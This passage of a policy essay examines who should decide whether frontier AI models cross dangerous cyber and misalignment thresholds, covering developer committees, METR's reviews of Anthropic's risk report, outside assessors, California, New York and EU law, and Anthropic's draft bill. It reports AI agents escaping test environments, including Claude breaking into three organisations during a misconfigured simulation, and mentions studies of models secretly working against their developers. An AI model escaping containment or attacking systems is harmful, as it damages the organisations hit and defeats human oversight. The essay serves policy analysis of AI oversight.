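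The advisory group has little independence from the people it advises. Leadership appoints its chair and members, who serve for a year at a time. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". That makes sense in an emergency, when waiting for the group could be dangerous, but it also lets a chief executive release a model before the group has finished.

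The board committee is further from the company's commercial side because it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the business. Zico Kolter chairs it, and its newest member is Paul Christiano, who evaluated frontier models for the US government, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The committee therefore has the expertise to question a rating, but it depends on management for most of its information.

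The staff who produce that information have had an unsettled year. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), by mid-August, days after announcing that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given its duties to other groups. David Robinson, the lead writer of the Astra system card, later resigned and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson thought the companies' culture mattered more than any specific rule. If he is right, a well-designed committee will not help much when the staff who report to it are under pressure to ship.

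Anthropic gives more parties a veto. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3.0 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust each a veto over big advances in capability. The trust chooses some of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, so at least one veto belongs to people who would not profit from a release. But Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, and the policy has no cyber threshold for the veto holders to apply to a model such as Mythos.

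### What outside reviewers have found

The best evidence on how well a developer judges itself comes from METR's reviews of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and they gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

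So Anthropic probably reached the right answer, but its argument might have led to the same answer even if the risk had been high. A conclusion that depends on a model's limited ability also becomes less reliable as models get stronger. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it did neither.

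A second, deeper review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined the danger that AI speeds up AI research until people can no longer keep up with it. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed it by mid-July. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold, which refers to "dramatic acceleration", already looked crossed. "Dramatic" is as open to interpretation as "many" in OpenAI's cyber threshold, and until then only Anthropic, which wrote the threshold, had interpreted it.

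METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees to study how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reported that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, which removes one reason to please a developer, but it still needs the developer's permission to see anything.

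The two reviews dealt with automated research and with models that act against their developers' wishes. Neither covered hacking or criminals misusing a model, and the August risk report had no separate section on cyberattack. METR's findings are therefore a reason to distrust unaided self-assessment in general, but they don't show that Anthropic misjudged the cyber risk from Mythos.

OpenAI's new outside assessors will not fill that gap either. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire signed agreements in November, and their first work is mostly on alignment and monitoring. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company. Sam Altman promised in September that outsiders would get the same access as employees. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the terms are much narrower, and none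 of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may say how the removal affects its conclusions.

The assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained about this in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She added that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. A follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would be more relevant to thresholds, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results affect its decisions to release models.

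Some researchers think formal auditing is premature. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors of loss-of-control risk have little to audit, because companies don't make standardised claims and there are no settled methods for testing them. This argument is persuasive for misalignment but less so for hacking, where an exploit either works or doesn't, and where the AI Security Institute and Irregular have already tested models they did not build. An auditor could check a rating of High or Critical today if the developer defined "many" and "hardened" in advance.

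Outside testers make mistakes too. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that a wrong setting at Irregular gave Claude real internet access during what should have been a simulation, and that the model broke into three organisations. An auditor that handles a dangerous model needs containment as good as the developer's.

### What the law requires

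California can't stop a model's release under SB 53, whatever the model can do. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it excludes models trained with less computing power, even those that are very good at hacking. Its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

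SB 53 in effect turns a company's own rules into legal duties, so a company that writes weaker rules has weaker duties. This gives developers a reason to keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) writes that its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond the law. The halt for Critical models is in that document, so California probably could not have fined OpenAI under SB 53 merely for reading "halt" loosely. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are also largely limited to models it has released. They cover models in internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model evades human oversight.

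Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety rules, made a similar complaint about Anthropic. He said its compliance framework was a weaker alternative to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and had no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Developers do need room to revise rules they wrote with little evidence, but rules hardly bind a company that can revise them and also judges whether it has kept them.

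New York came closer to deciding the matter by law. The original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The rewritten act dropped that prohibition, but it creates a state office to oversee developers, who must report incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code of practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories must assess the risk of cyber offence, set out in advance how much risk they will accept, go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, and report to the EU's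 AI Office by the time the model reaches the market.

In Europe, the developer still judges first whether a model has crossed the threshold, but its decision is no longer final. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $900 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

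### Europe's first test of these powers

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December, though it may wait until January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it has only requested information from the companies, and it received their answers on 24 November. It asked how many times their agents had escaped test environments, whether any European organisations were affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since.

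The legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

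How courts read the exemption matters for thresholds as well as for escaped agents. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development, because such a model might do harm before anyone sells it. If courts read the exemption broadly, the Commission could act against a model that OpenAI had released but might have to leave the same model alone before release. On the official's reading, the Commission could act before release, but only after something had gone wrong.

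### American intervention without a threshold

The US government has intervened more often than one would expect from its laws. In the spring, the White House objected to wider access to Mythos Preview. In June, the government used export controls against Fable 5 and asked for limits on access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The action on Fable 5 came within about a week of its release, which shows how quickly a government can move. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, and a request has no legal force. Neither tool requires officials to say in advance what a model must be able to do before they intervene, or what safeguards would satisfy them. Without this information, developers can't prepare, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat every company equally.

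The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models, including for abilities that affect national security. It has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements that date from 2024. CAISI can warn of a danger but can't order a company to hold a model back.

Much of the rest of the federal process is voluntary too. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, and it cited the accord when it announced its four assessors, as ITPro reported. But the company chose the assessors and agreed on the scope of their work with them. Chan and Huamani wrote that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, which seems inconsistent with its actions in June.

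### The Frontier Act and Anthropic's draft

Congress could give the government a regular power to block models. The main bill is the Frontier Act, and in October Politico published a confidential alternative that Anthropic had been circulating. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would not require model evaluators to be licensed, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill. thezvi treated it as a reworking of the Frontier Act, tougher on some points and softer on others. He doubted that the draft was better than no law, because it would displace so much state law.

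Calvin said the draft set an "enormously high bar" for the government. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but pointed out that he had publicly argued in June that the government should be able to block releases. Anthropic also said the part about state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

The trouble with Anthropic's draft is the word "imminent". A capability threshold exists so that people can act before anyone has planned an attack, when none is imminent. A 3% yearly chance of an attack that costs $200 billion is an expected loss of $6 billion a year, yet a judge could fairly find that the attack would probably not happen. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it could not have named an attacker, a target or a date. If the government had sought a court order for the same restriction under the draft, it would almost certainly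 have failed.

A high bar protects companies from officials who dislike them. Anthropic has reason to want that protection, since it clashed with the Defense Department in February and Amodei wrote that the company's public stance could have seriously damaged its future. But a court could guard against political abuse by requiring evidence about the model's abilities and safeguards, without requiring proof that disaster is near.

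### Four possible judges

| Who decides | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Highest | Hours or days | Lowest | Rating a model too low in order to sell it |
| An independent auditor | High, if it gets full access | Weeks or months | Partial, while the developer controls access | Softening a report to keep that access |
| A licensing agency | Depends on whom it can hire | Slow, unless the law sets deadlines | Independent of developers, but not of politicians | Blocking a disfavoured company, or protecting large ones from competitors |
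| A court | Low, so it relies on expert witnesses | Days for an emergency order, otherwise months | Highest | Long delays by whichever side gains from them |

Only developers can watch a model during training, before outsiders know it exists. OpenAI concluded on a single night in August that Astra might be Critical and began to tighten its controls the next day. No agency or auditor could have done that without staff already inside the company. Any workable system will therefore have to rely on developers to raise the alarm, and should penalize them if they stay silent.

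An auditor can test a claim without having to run the company or please voters. METR showed the value of this independence when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk but questioned whether the company had correctly applied its own threshold. Time is a problem, since METR's data covered 11 weeks, nearly three times the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release. But a cyber audit could be much quicker if the auditor prepared its targets beforehand, as the AI Security Institute did with Zero Energy.

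Unlike the other three options, licensing can bind every developer before release. A careful company then loses less by waiting, because careless rivals must wait too. Licensing also places the burden of proof on the company that will profit, as with new medicines. However, an agency that must approve every model could become slow, and it would have to hire people whom AI companies can pay far more. A government might also invent safety reasons to refuse a licence.

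Courts are slow and know little about exploits, but they must give reasons, hear both sides and allow an appeal. They are better suited to reviewing a decision to block a model than to making it. If the government had to win in court before it could stop a release, the model might be on sale, or its weights on the internet, by the time the judge had heard the experts.

These judges can share the decision, because it has separate parts. Whether a model can exploit many hardened systems is a technical question, and a yes from either the developer or an independent tester should be enough to settle it. If each misses one crossing in five and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only one in 25. This rule also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, nearly 10% of those models will face an unnecessary delay. And if the tester only reads the developer's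 own report, as METR did in October, it will tend to repeat the developer's mistakes, and the pair may still miss almost one crossing in five.

Deciding what to do after a crossing is a political question as well as a technical one, because it means weighing other people's safety against the model's benefits. A public agency should make that decision. It could order a short hold, perhaps 30 days, when the developer or the tester reports a crossing and the safeguards have not passed an outside test. To extend the hold, the agency would have to persuade a court that the remaining risk was serious, but not that an attack was imminent. This would give the government less freedom than it took with Fable 5 but more than Anthropic's draft would allow. The hold on an open-weight model has to begin before publication, because not even the Commission could recall the model afterward.
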